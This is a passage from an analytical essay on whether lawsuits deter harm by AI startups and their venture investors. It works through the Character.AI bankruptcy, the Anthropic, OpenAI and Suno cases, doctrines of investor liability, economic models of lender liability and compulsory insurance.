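Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or real people, and it became very popular with teenagers. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it in 2021 after leaving Google. The company's investors exited after a user died but before the lawsuit over the death was filed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Investors led by Andreessen Horowitz put in $150 million at a $1 billion valuation |
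| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user in Florida, dies by suicide |
| August 2024 | Google makes a $2.7 billion deal, and the venture investors sell their shares |
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sues the company, its founders and Google |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | Google and Character.AI agree to settle Garcia's case and four others |
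| 12 October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |
| 2 December 2026 | It announces a winning bid of just over $32 million for the app |

In the August 2024 deal, Google hired back both founders and bought a licence to some of Character.AI's technology, according to Fortune (2026). *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the 2023 funding round. At that rate, the $150 million invested in 2023 became about $375 million in seventeen months. Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024) noted that no investor kept a stake, although a partner at Andreessen Horowitz was due to stay on the board for a time.

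Garcia sued less than three months later. The harm had happened while the venture investors owned the company, but she and the other families never had a claim on the money those investors took out. A fund can escape a lawsuit this way without foreseeing it, and there is no sign that these investors sold to avoid one. Axios attributes the deal to the founders, who were tired of raising the enormous sums needed to train their own models, and to Google, which wanted to catch up in AI.

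The deal also separated the most valuable parts of Character.AI from the riskiest. Google took the founders, about 30 of the roughly 130 employees and the right to use the technology. It left behind the app, its teenage users and any claims they might have. This resembles the corporate splitting that LoPucki described, in which the entity that causes the harm owns little. Technology companies were also using such deals to get talent without buying whole companies, which antitrust regulators might have blocked, so avoiding injury claims probably wasn't the purpose.

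After the buyout, employees owned what was left of the company, according to Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a summary of a Financial Times article. They replaced funds that owned many risky companies, while they themselves owned only this one and stood to lose both their shares and their jobs if it failed.

### Did the lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

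When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The operational problems appear to have been the largest, judging by the company's own figures. The company said its legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that its business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

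*Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays Koebler's reporting on the chief executive's court declaration. Computing cost Character.AI $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, even after the company added advertising. It cut its computing bill further by switching to cheaper chips and building on free open models, but it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026.

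In the first eight months of 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Even with its best-ever monthly revenue every month and no legal or other expenses, it would have lost more than $4 million a month. Legal costs could therefore have accounted for at most about half of its losses, and probably much less, because it must have had other expenses and months with lower revenue.

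Lawsuits may have done more damage by discouraging new investors. Koebler argued that other AI companies also lost money on computing, but they could keep raising more or pay for AI out of advertising profits. According to Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau's *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*, Character.AI's executives talked to investors in 2025, when several families were already suing, about raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion. A $300 million round would have covered about three years of losses at the 2026 rate, but the company was bankrupt about a year after those talks.

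Character.AI probably needed new money to cover its running costs, and the lawsuits were probably one of several reasons it couldn't raise enough. Investors might have stayed away because they could not tell how much it would owe to injured users, or equally because it had never made a profit and had lost its founders. The talks show that fundraising still seemed possible after the first lawsuits.

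### What was left for creditors

Character.AI filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company announced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that the court had approved rules for an auction on 4 November.

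Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and models at a bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). As of 5 December, both sales still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was due on 7 December.

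Together the two bids come to about $52 million, or roughly 2 percent of the value at which the venture investors had sold. The company owes at least $50 million, and the bids might cover much of its debt if the total is close to that minimum. Legal fees and other bankruptcy costs are paid before ordinary creditors. Families who had not yet settled and the company's suppliers would share whatever remained. The families usually couldn't sue the app's new owner, because a buyer in this kind of sale normally takes the business free of old claims.

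So a new owner can keep the app running without taking on the debts incurred under the old one. Who lost money is what matters for deterrence. Employees with shares will probably receive little or nothing for them, and creditors may not receive everything they are owed. The venture investors, who had the most influence over the company while it was growing fastest, made two and a half times their money.

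### What changed for children?

Character.AI did become safer for children. In the week that Garcia sued, it announced new protections for minors and a pop-up that directs users who mention suicide to a helpline. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, it introduced a separate model for teenagers with stricter limits. In November 2025, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

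Given the timing, the lawsuits probably caused the first changes, or at least hurried them. The company must have started work on its new model for teenagers before the Texas families sued, since it could hardly have designed one in a few days, but it may have started after Garcia sued. The changes were fairly cheap compared with the company's computing bill.

The ban in November 2025 has more possible causes. By then the Federal Trade Commission was questioning Character.AI and other makers of companion chatbots, and California had passed a law regulating such products. Two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the company announced its decision. In its announcement, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits had helped draw that attention by making the deaths public and supplying many of the details. But the ban came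 about 21 months after Setzer died and 13 months after his mother sued.

Regulators still had influence in the bankruptcy. According to Bot Mutiny, dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, and they reserved the right to object. Under the terms Character.AI announced in December, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Injured families have far less influence in a bankruptcy, where they are mainly creditors competing for a share of the money.

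### The claims against Google and the founders

Garcia also sued Google, Shazeer and De Freitas (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Her lawyers argued that Google shared responsibility for technology it had helped develop. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case, including the claims against Google. The ruling mattered because Google could pay any likely judgment, while Character.AI was losing millions of dollars a month.

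Google and Character.AI told the courts in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that the agreement covered Garcia's suit and four related ones, and that its terms are confidential. The settlement also ended these families' claims against the founders. Outsiders can't tell how much the families received or how much of it Google paid.

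Suing Google probably helped these families, since a claim against Character.AI alone would have lost much of its value nine months later. The effect on deterrence is less clear. A large technology company planning a similar deal now knows that injured users may sue it, and may ask more questions about the startup's product first. If it then pays less for a dangerous startup, venture investors will finally have a reason to care. But the settlement set no precedent on whether Google was liable, and because the amount is secret, the next buyer will find it hard to work out how much less to pay.

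The founders' careers did not obviously suffer. Shazeer helped lead Google's flagship Gemini models after returning, and has since moved to OpenAI, according to Harrison Dupré. That fits Dyck and colleagues' finding that founders accused of fraud later started as many new companies as other founders did. But Shazeer is such a prominent researcher that his career is weak evidence about ordinary founders.

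### Anthropic pays authors $1.5 billion

Several authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 because it had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on books was lawful, but that the law did not excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled before a trial over the piracy, agreeing to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

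A trial could have cost far more. Copyright law would have allowed an award of anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion for 500,000 books. Anthropic had raised a total of $32 billion by October 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so an award near the top of that range would have bankrupted it. Like the startups in the previous section, it faced a claim that could have closed it, but it had enough money to settle.

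The agreement required Anthropic to pay $300 million soon after the judge's preliminary approval, which came in September 2025, and another $300 million soon after final approval. Anthropic also had to make two payments of $450 million each, plus interest, one within a year of the preliminary approval and the other within two years.

| What $1.5 billion is compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
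| Money Anthropic had raised by October 2025 | $32 billion | 4.7% |
| Its latest funding round, in September 2025 | $13 billion | 11.5% |
| Its valuation in that round | $183 billion | 0.8% |
| Its valuation in the November 2026 share offering | $1.5 trillion | 0.1% |

Investors knew about the lawsuit when they put in the $13 billion. Alsup had already allowed it to proceed on behalf of a large class of authors. The delay in payment also helped Anthropic because the company was growing quickly. By the third quarter of 2026, one of the $450 million instalments equalled about two and a half days of its revenue.

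Anthropic began changing how it gets books before the authors sued. Early in 2024 it hired a former Google executive to obtain books legally, and it then bought millions of printed copies and scanned them. Evidence in the case showed that legal concerns had made its staff less keen on pirated books. The fear of being sued therefore seems to have deterred Anthropic to some extent, but it kept the pirated files, which the settlement required it to destroy.

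The settlement makes piracy look like a bad bargain for other companies. Suppose buying and scanning a book costs $50. If pirating it could cost $3,000 later, buying is cheaper whenever the chance of having to pay is more than about 1.7 percent. This is close to the ideal case for liability because the precaution is cheap, a court can count the books, and companies could tell from Alsup's ruling what they were allowed to do.

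A company can download a pirate library in days, while buying and scanning millions of books takes many months. If getting the books sooner raised Anthropic's value by just 1 percent, the gain at its September 2025 valuation would be $1.8 billion, more than the settlement cost. Nobody knows whether it did, but investors who compare the two sums may not conclude that Anthropic made a mistake. They would have much more reason to worry if a judge had ordered the company to destroy its models along with the files.

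The authors' success is also weak evidence of how people injured by an AI system would fare in court. Copyright law sets minimum damages for each infringed work, and the authors could sue as one large class. Someone whose medical records were leaked by an AI agent would have to show who was responsible and how much harm the leak caused, often without either advantage.

### OpenAI and its investors' money

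OpenAI faces a wider range of claims than Anthropic did. The New York Times and several groups of authors have sued it over copyright, and families have sued it over deaths. Semafor, citing an October 2025 Financial Times report, put OpenAI's insurance for AI risks at up to $300 million, though accounts of the amount conflicted. The copyright claims alone could reach billions of dollars. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

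The sums are small compared with what investors have put in. If OpenAI had to pay $5 billion and its insurers covered $300 million, the remaining $4.7 billion would be about 8 percent of the $60 billion OpenAI had raised by then, and less than 0.6 percent of the $852 billion at which investors later valued the company. An investor with a 1 percent stake would lose $47 million on shares worth $8.5 billion.

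Paying claims from investors' money should give a company a better incentive to take care than insurance does. An insurer that charges careful and careless companies the same premium removes the reward for being careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. If OpenAI pays for its own accidents, its shareholders save a dollar for every dollar of damages it avoids. Money spent on claims also can't be spent on computing, and that loss may matter more to a company racing its rivals than a slight fall in its valuation.

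OpenAI responded quickly to the best-known lawsuit against it over a user's death. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The suit probably sped this up, although the Federal Trade Commission had by then begun its inquiry into companion chatbots, and news coverage of the case was intense. Parental controls cost little and barely change the product for adults. A lawsuit that led OpenAI to delay or withdraw a valuable model would be stronger evidence for deterrence.

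Tech Policy Press reported that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states followed in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. States can ask courts for orders as well as money, and the ACLU's case against Clearview suggests that an order may have more effect than a payment. OpenAI could afford almost any penalty these suits are likely to produce, but an order requiring strict age checks could affect how many people use ChatGPT and how they use it.

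### Suno and the price of a lawsuit

Investors may back an AI company even when they expect a lawsuit from the beginning, as happened with Suno, whose software generates songs from written descriptions. Antonio Rodriguez, a partner at the venture firm Matrix and an early investor in Suno, told Rolling Stone in March 2024 that his firm had to underwrite the risk that record labels would sue. He said he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started with deals with the labels, because it needed to build its product without those constraints.

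Rodriguez had taken the lawsuit into account and thought that breaking into the market without a licence was worth more to Suno than the lawsuit would cost. He didn't need a portfolio to make that risk bearable. In the formula from the first section, getting permission was the care that Suno could have taken, and the burden of taking it included the delay and the limits that the labels would have imposed.

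Suno raised $125 million in May 2024, at a reported valuation of $500 million. The three largest record companies sued it the next month and asked for up to $150,000 for each song it had copied. At that rate, 10,000 songs would cost $1.5 billion. Investors put another $250 million into Suno in November 2025, while the suits were pending, at a valuation of $2.45 billion.

That was a reasonable bet for someone who could lose only the money invested. An investor who thought the labels had a 30 percent chance of destroying Suno, and expected to triple the investment otherwise, would more than double the money on average. As in Shavell's model, a claim ten times as large would not have changed this calculation.

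Within days of the November funding round, Warner Music settled and gave Suno a licence. Suno agreed to replace its models in 2026 with ones trained on licensed music, and to stop free users from downloading their songs. The lawsuit clearly caused these changes, since they were terms of the deal that ended Warner's case. The labels had turned down similar offers from some of Carrier's interviewees.

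Suno's investors did well despite the suit. The company's valuation rose almost fivefold between the two funding rounds, and the licence from Warner reduced the remaining risk. An investor looking for the next Suno might back a company that copies copyrighted work before negotiating licences, much as Uber broke taxi rules before negotiating over them. Rodriguez had expected the labels to sue Suno's wealthy investors too, but in 2024 they sued only the company.

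## Can the law make investors pay, and would that make startups safer?

American courts rarely make investors pay a startup's debts, and almost never do so when the investor only supplied money. A rule that made such investors pay would give them a reason to care about harm to strangers. It could also make some founders less careful, because investors who expect to pay damages will want a larger share of the company, which leaves founders with a smaller one.

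Claimants usually turn to investors when the startup has nothing left. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes a former employee who won a judgment against the startup Teespring. When he tried to collect, he allegedly found that the company had sold its assets in a deal that benefited its investors. In 2023 he sued one of them, Hydrazine Capital, a fund affiliated with Sam Altman, for conspiracy and aiding a fraud. He had to make claims like these because investors are not liable merely for owning shares in a company that cannot pay.

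### From the company's debts to its owners

The most direct way to make investors pay is for a court to disregard the company's separate legal identity, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The claimant generally has to show that an owner ran the company as an extension of their own affairs, for instance by mixing its money with theirs, and that treating the two as separate would be unjust. Leaving the company short of money counts against an owner but seldom decides the case. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) gives the example of taxi companies that carried only the minimum insurance the law required, which covered a small fraction of the loss in a serious crash. Courts refused to make the shareholders pay the rest.

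A venture-backed startup keeps its own accounts, holds board meetings and has several unrelated owners, so a court has little reason to treat it as an extension of any one fund. In *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, Millon proposes a test that is easier to meet. Owners of a business likely to injure people would lose limited liability if they had provided neither reasonable insurance nor cash reserves. A startup that sells hacking agents and spends all its money on computing might fit that description. But startups are supposed to spend their investors' money, and a court would have to decide how much cash a two-year-old company should have kept in reserve.

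Shareholders may also have to return money they took out. Hansmann and Kraakman note that state law commonly keeps shareholders liable for a dissolved company's debts for three to five years, up to the amount they received when it closed. Investors in a failed startup usually receive little, so this rule rarely helps the startup's victims much.

Under federal securities law, someone who controls a company (a "control person") can be liable when the company breaks that law. The federal appeals court in New York also requires "culpable participation", meaning that the controller played some blameworthy part, while other appeals courts require less. Under either standard, the rule protects people who traded the company's securities and doesn't help other victims, such as a clinic whose records an AI agent has leaked.

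Aiding and abetting covers a wider range of wrongs but is harder to prove. Aran and Packin say a claimant must show that the startup committed a wrong, that the investor actually knew about it, and that the investor gave substantial help. It is not enough to show that the investor would have discovered the problem by asking more questions. Some courts accept "willful blindness" in place of knowledge, but the claimant must then prove that the investor deliberately tried to ignore clear warnings. Claimants rely mostly on state law because in 1994 the Supreme Court barred private suits for aiding securities fraud under the main federal statute.

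This gives venture firms a reason not to ask for security reports, because a partner who reads about an agent's security flaws and then funds its launch is easier to sue than one who never asked.

The last route is to sue investors for their own conduct. An investor who personally directs a dangerous decision can be liable like anybody else, which is roughly what plaintiffs alleged against Napster's backers and Juul's directors. The US Justice Department made a similar argument against a private equity firm that owned a pharmacy accused of paying illegal kickbacks, saying the firm had substantial control over the pharmacy's operations, including decisions about compliance. In 2019 the firm, the pharmacy and two executives agreed to pay $21.36 million. But unlike private equity firms, which usually own most of a company, venture funds usually own a minority stake. The law doesn't generally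 require minority shareholders to supervise a company for the benefit of outsiders.

Investors can also be sued for praising a startup. Customers of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX sued the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Paradigm and the private equity firm Thoma Bravo, alleging that their investments and public endorsements had made FTX look safe. One of the legal theories is negligent misrepresentation, which covers false information that someone carelessly supplies to guide other people's business decisions. Claimants must show that they reasonably relied on the information and lost money, and courts usually also require a special relationship between the claimant and the defendant. Courts tend to dismiss general enthusiasm as "puffery". This theory would help bystanders even less than customers, because a person harmed by somebody else's AI agent has probably never heard the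 investor's opinion of it.

### Who sues venture firms?

In *A Fresh Look at VC Litigation*, law professors Emily Strauss and Abraham Cable searched court records for suits involving venture firms that were active between 2014 and mid-2025. They found that about a quarter of the firms had been in at least one, which they say is far below the rate for listed companies but higher than Silicon Valley's reputation for avoiding lawsuits would suggest. The figure includes suits that venture firms brought, so the share that faced a claim may be somewhat lower. It excludes suits that named only a startup or the investors' representatives on its board.

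Larger and better-established firms appeared in court more often. Cable and Strauss think this is because plaintiffs look for defendants who can pay, and the number of suits did rise roughly in line with venture investment instead of jumping after scandals. But firms that back more startups also have more occasions to be sued.

Business torts, which include fraud, unjust enrichment and interference with contracts, made up about a third of all claims. Claims that someone had breached a duty to shareholders rose to nearly 40 percent of the suits by the end of the period. Most people who bring such claims are shareholders, founders, employees or business partners who had dealings with the startup or the venture firm and lost money. Strangers injured by a startup's product would normally sue for negligence or under product liability, neither of which is among the study's main categories.

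A suit can hurt a venture firm's business even if it costs little. Atanasov, Ivanov and Litvak (2012), in *Does Reputation Limit Opportunistic Behavior in the VC Industry?*, compared firms that had been sued with similar firms that had not. The sued firms later raised less money and made fewer investments. Older and larger firms were less likely to be sued, the opposite of what Cable and Strauss found for a later period. The older data, which end in 2007, are consistent with firms with good reputations behaving better, while the newer data are consistent with plaintiffs targeting firms with more money.

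Founders seem to suffer less than their investors do. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, founders accused of fraud went on starting companies at the usual rate, whereas executives of listed companies usually face severe consequences for fraud. The two results on venture capital are compatible because a venture firm that cheats founders will have that held against it when it next competes for a deal, while a founder accused of misleading investors may still look like someone who could build a huge company.

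Neither study covers how the market treats an investor whose startup injured outsiders. I expect a smaller penalty than Atanasov and colleagues found, because injured outsiders have no future business to offer the venture firm.

Cable and Strauss argue against making investors liable more widely. They think courts should hold investors responsible only if they took actual control of a startup or did something culpable themselves. Auditors and underwriters have a legal duty to check the companies they deal with, but such a duty would suit venture investors badly because they look for extreme bets, hold many stakes and monitor each one lightly. Cable and Strauss doubt that venture capital could survive it in anything like its present form.

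The strongest argument against investor liability is that lawsuits follow wealth. If careful investors are as likely to be sued as careless ones, they are in the same position as the music startups that expected a lawsuit whatever they did. Business torts make this worse because a weak claim can survive long enough to force an expensive search through an investor's files, which pushes the investor to settle. The argument that liability would change venture capital is less persuasive when startups harm outsiders. If a startup is profitable only because strangers bear the losses from its accidents, losing it may be a gain. But startups also create benefits that their investors never collect, and a broad liability rule would discourage those too.

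### Making every shareholder pay a share

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed a much simpler rule than the existing doctrines. When a company cannot pay the people it has injured, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their holdings, whether or not they controlled the company or knew of the danger. Lenders and suppliers, who can bargain over their risks, would still have no claim on the shareholders.

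In one example, a wealthy investor owns 5 percent of a hotel company and two hoteliers with little money own 95 percent. A fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay. Under a proportional rule, the investor owes $10 million. If liability were joint and several, the investor could owe the full $200 million and would have to investigate every other shareholder's wealth before buying in. The proportional rule avoids that, but the victims may never collect the hoteliers' $190 million share.

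The rule would correct much of the distortion that limited liability causes in AI startups. In the earlier example, a startup would probably fail but could do $200 million of harm whether or not it failed, and its owners skipped a $5 million safety programme because it saved them only $0.8 million. If all the shareholders could pay their shares of the damages, the programme would save them the full $16 million. If founders and employees with no savings owned 40 percent, it would still save the owners about $9.9 million together, enough to make it worth buying.

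The rule would matter much less at a frontier developer than at a startup. Suppose Anthropic caused a $1 trillion disaster and had $200 billion left to pay victims. A shareholder with $1,000 of stock at the November offering price would lose the $1,000 and owe about $530 more. Shareholders already have most of that incentive to avoid the disaster, since their shares would become worthless even without the rule. At a startup with $5 million in assets and a possible $200 million accident, the rule would raise the owners' potential loss fortyfold, from $5 million to $200 million.

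#### Which shareholders owe the money?

Because shares change hands, the law must set a date that determines which shareholders are liable. Hansmann and Kraakman rejected the date of the injury because some harms, such as asbestos disease, develop over ten or twenty years. They also rejected the date of the judgment because shareholders could sell during the trial. They proposed holding liable whoever owned the shares at the earliest of three moments: when victims sued, when managers learned that a suit was highly probable, or when the company dissolved without a successor.

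That choice would have worked poorly at Character.AI, whose venture investors sold between Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit. The employees who owned the company afterwards would have owed any shortfall, and the funds nothing, unless the managers already thought a suit highly probable at the time of the sale. A rule based on the date of the injury would have made the funds liable. It would also suit many AI accidents better than it suits asbestos, since a database break-in usually leaves a dated record.

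#### Can shareholders avoid the rule?

The law professor Joseph Grundfest predicted that risky shares would end up with people nobody could collect from, such as foreign investors whose courts would not enforce an American judgment. Companies could also raise money through warrants or convertible bonds, which give investors much of the gain from shares without technically being shares. Hansmann and Kraakman replied in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (1992) that courts could treat such securities as shares when companies used them to escape liability. They also suggested requiring investors within reach of American courts to hold at least 60 percent of the shares in dangerous industries, with exceptions for companies that bought a lot of insurance.

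The reply works better for a listed chemical company than for a startup. Young companies routinely raise their first money through notes that convert into shares later, for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, so a court could not easily infer an intention to evade liability. Venture funds add another problem, because the fund is the startup's shareholder and the fund's own investors also have limited liability. A fund that has already paid out the proceeds of its successful investments may have nothing left when a claim arrives. To collect from the pension funds and endowments that invest in the fund, victims would need a rule that made these limited partners liable or required the fund to hold money back.

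LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that the proportional rule could require thousands of lawsuits to collect one debt. He proposes instead a federal law that would make only the people who actually control a company liable for its torts, so victims could usually bring a single suit. Whoever was in control when the wrongful act took place would still owe the money after selling, which would close the gap that early exits create. Anyone who failed to pay could no longer do business in the United States.

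At most startups, though, no single venture fund is in control. LoPucki's rule would therefore fall mainly on founders, whose wealth is usually tied up in the company that has just failed. It would also reward investors for staying out of safety decisions, because it applies only to those who use control, not to those who merely could. The proportional rule avoids this problem because an investor liable for 20 percent of the damages would owe that share whether or not it took part in those decisions.

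### How liability for investors can reduce care

In *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (1995) showed that making a lender pay for a borrower's accidents can lead to more accidents. The result depends on what the lender charges for taking on the risk.

Suppose a founder with no savings borrows $10 million. Without an accident, the startup will be worth $40 million. An accident would make it worthless and cause $100 million of harm. The chance of an accident is 20 percent, or 10 percent if the founder puts extra effort into safety. That effort costs the founder the equivalent of $2 million, and the lender cannot observe it.

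If the lender is not liable, it asks to be repaid $11.1 million if there is no accident, which gives it $10 million on average from a careful founder. The founder keeps the other $28.9 million. Care raises the chance of keeping that money by 10 percentage points, which is worth $2.9 million, so the founder takes care.

Suppose instead that the lender must pay for all the harm. Even with a careful founder, it expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it must ask for $22.2 million. That would leave the founder $17.8 million if all goes well, and care would be worth only $1.8 million to the founder, less than it costs, so the founder stops taking care. The lender foresees this, expects to pay $20 million in damages, and raises its demand to $37.5 million. The founder still expects to make some money and goes ahead, with twice the chance of an accident.

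| Lender's liability after an accident | Repayment if there is no accident | Left for the founder | Value of care to the founder | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11.1m | $28.9m | $2.9m | 10% |
| $50m | $16.7m | $23.3m | $2.3m | 10% |
| $100m | $37.5m | $2.5m | $0.3m | 20% |

In this example, the founder takes care as long as the lender's liability stays below $80 million. Pitchford likewise found that partial liability works best, and that a minimum equity requirement can be just as efficient, though victims may get less money from the lender.

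A venture investor would ask for shares instead of interest, but the arithmetic is the same. To break even, the investor needs about 28 percent of this startup with no liability and about 94 percent with full liability. Few founders would work for the remaining 6 percent, so the startup might never begin. That would prevent the accident, but it would also waste a startup that, with a careful founder, would have been worth $14 million more than all its costs, including the expected harm.

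This analysis assumes that the investor cannot see whether the founder takes care. An investor who could check would make care a condition of funding, since it cuts expected damages by $10 million for an effort worth $2 million. *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* reaches a similar conclusion about banks. Full liability works well when the bank knows what the firm is doing, but the case for it is weaker when the bank does not. Venture investors can monitor firms better than most lenders can, because they often sit on the board and release money in stages. They can confirm that a startup has hired a security team, but it is much harder for them to judge whether the team's tests would catch a dangerous agent.

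Pitchford (2001), in a reply also titled *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, accepted that the harmful effect is weaker when creditors are wealthy and have strong bargaining power. An investor who sets the terms can leave the founder enough to make taking care worthwhile, if that saves more in damages than it costs. Investors may have less of this power than usual in an AI boom, when funds are competing for the best-known founders.

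Liability can also make investors more willing to rescue a company after an accident. *Environmental Risks* finds that a liable bank is more willing to refinance a firm that has had an accident, and that a firm expecting a rescue invests less in prevention. Juul's early investors put new money into the company while they were defendants, which suggests that liable shareholders could also rescue a firm. Victims are more likely to be paid if investors rescue a startup, but a startup that expects a rescue has less reason to prevent accidents.

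### Evidence from polluters and bankers

No country has tried making venture investors liable for their startups' accidents, so the evidence comes from other kinds of owner.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied American companies that own polluting subsidiaries. Under a 1980 law on toxic waste, some courts had held parent companies responsible for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. In 1998 the Supreme Court narrowed that responsibility, which gave some parents more protection but changed little for others. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent compared with the rest. The increase appears to have come from lower spending on pollution control, not from higher production.

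This is good evidence that owners' liability affects care, and it is more relevant than the fraud cases because it involves harm to outsiders. But a parent company can order its subsidiary to install a filter, while a fund with 15 percent of a startup can only ask, threaten to withhold the next round of funding, or try to persuade the other investors. A similar change would therefore probably have a smaller effect on venture investors. The effect could instead be larger because many startups have almost no assets of their own at risk, while most subsidiaries have some, so investors' liability would make up more of the total threat.

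In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied people who ran banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when new laws protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less of the household's wealth at stake. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The difference was largest among bankers with wealthy wives, as we would expect if personal exposure was the cause.

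The bankers were much more like founders, or a venture partner who runs a startup for a time, than like a fund. They made the risky decisions and stood to lose their own property. A venture partner who votes for a dangerous launch usually risks the fund's money and a share of its future profits. The study therefore supports personal liability for the people who decide, but offers little evidence about passive shareholders.

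Limiting the bankers' liability did not detectably increase local investment, which gives supporters of stricter rules some reason to doubt that liability drives money away. But a nineteenth-century bank lending to its neighbours is a poor guide to a venture fund, which can move its money to another industry or country.

### Should investors have to check?

Aran and Packin propose something milder than liability for every shareholder. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to issue non-binding guidance on what investors should examine before they buy into a startup. The venture industry could turn this guidance into a voluntary code. Independent auditors would examine late-stage startups and those that hold customers' money, and regulators would take enforcement action only for fraud and gross negligence.

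The checklist is meant to catch financial fraud, so it covers accounts, internal controls and founders' backgrounds. A version for AI could ask whether an outside specialist had tried to make the agent break into systems, who could shut it down, and whether the startup had insurance. An investor who asks these questions alone may lose the deal to a faster rival. A shared standard would reduce that risk, because the delay matters less if every serious investor asks them.

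A voluntary code is weak because the people who pay for the checks gain little from them. Sequoia lost $150 million on FTX, but the same fund had about $7.5 billion of gains on other companies. The pension funds and endowments that invest in venture funds could demand more care, but they usually sign agreements that excuse the venture firm's honest mistakes, and they too hold many other investments. Aran and Packin acknowledge that this arrangement can suit everyone in the fund while leaving outsiders exposed. They still reject mandatory checks because they fear that investors would treat the checks as a formality and avoid unusual ideas.

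They also suggest that regulators offer a safe harbour, which would protect investors who follow the guidance from liability. This would add almost no protection against claims for harm to outsiders today, because passive investors already face so little liability. It would matter more alongside a capped version of the proportional rule. Suppose a fund that put $5 million into a startup could owe injured outsiders up to $10 million more, unless it had paid for an independent safety audit. An audit costing $100,000 would then make sense if the fund saw more than a 1 percent chance of owing the full amount. The cap would limit the effect Pitchford described, and the fund could no longer lower its legal risk by not asking about safety. But an audit done at the time of investment covers only the product as it is then, and the startup may release a very different agent six months later.

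## Does compulsory insurance restore the incentive to take care?

Several scholars want governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nearly every US state does with drivers. Under such a financial responsibility requirement, a company may not operate until it has shown that it can pay for harm. The scholars favor this because an insurer that must pay for a startup's accidents has a reason to keep checking for as long as the policy lasts, while an investor who pays for a safety audit learns about only one version of a product.

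Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for its risk now. A startup that will run out of cash in 2028 has little reason to fear a judgment in 2031, but it still has to pay this year's premium. The premium also reflects harm that the company could not afford to pay for. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Cutting the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves that person $100. If the law requires $500,000 of cover and the insurer lowers the premium as the risk falls, the same precaution saves $500.

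### Can the insurer see how careful the company is?

That result depends on the insurer charging careful companies less. In an earlier example, a product had a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm, and a $3 million safety programme would cut the chance to 2 percent. Under strict liability, a company with $20 million skipped the programme and a company with $50 million bought it. Suppose the law now makes both insure the full $100 million, and insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

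If the insurer can check whether a company has the programme, it charges $2 million to a company that has it and $10 million to one that doesn't. The programme costs $3 million and cuts the premium by $8 million, so both companies buy it. If the insurer cannot check, it has to charge the same premium either way. Neither company then buys the programme, because the insurer pays for any accident and the programme saves the company nothing. The insurer foresees this and charges $10 million.

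| Company's assets | No insurance | Full insurance, insurer can check | Full insurance, insurer cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | No care | Care | No care |
| $50m | Care | Care | No care |

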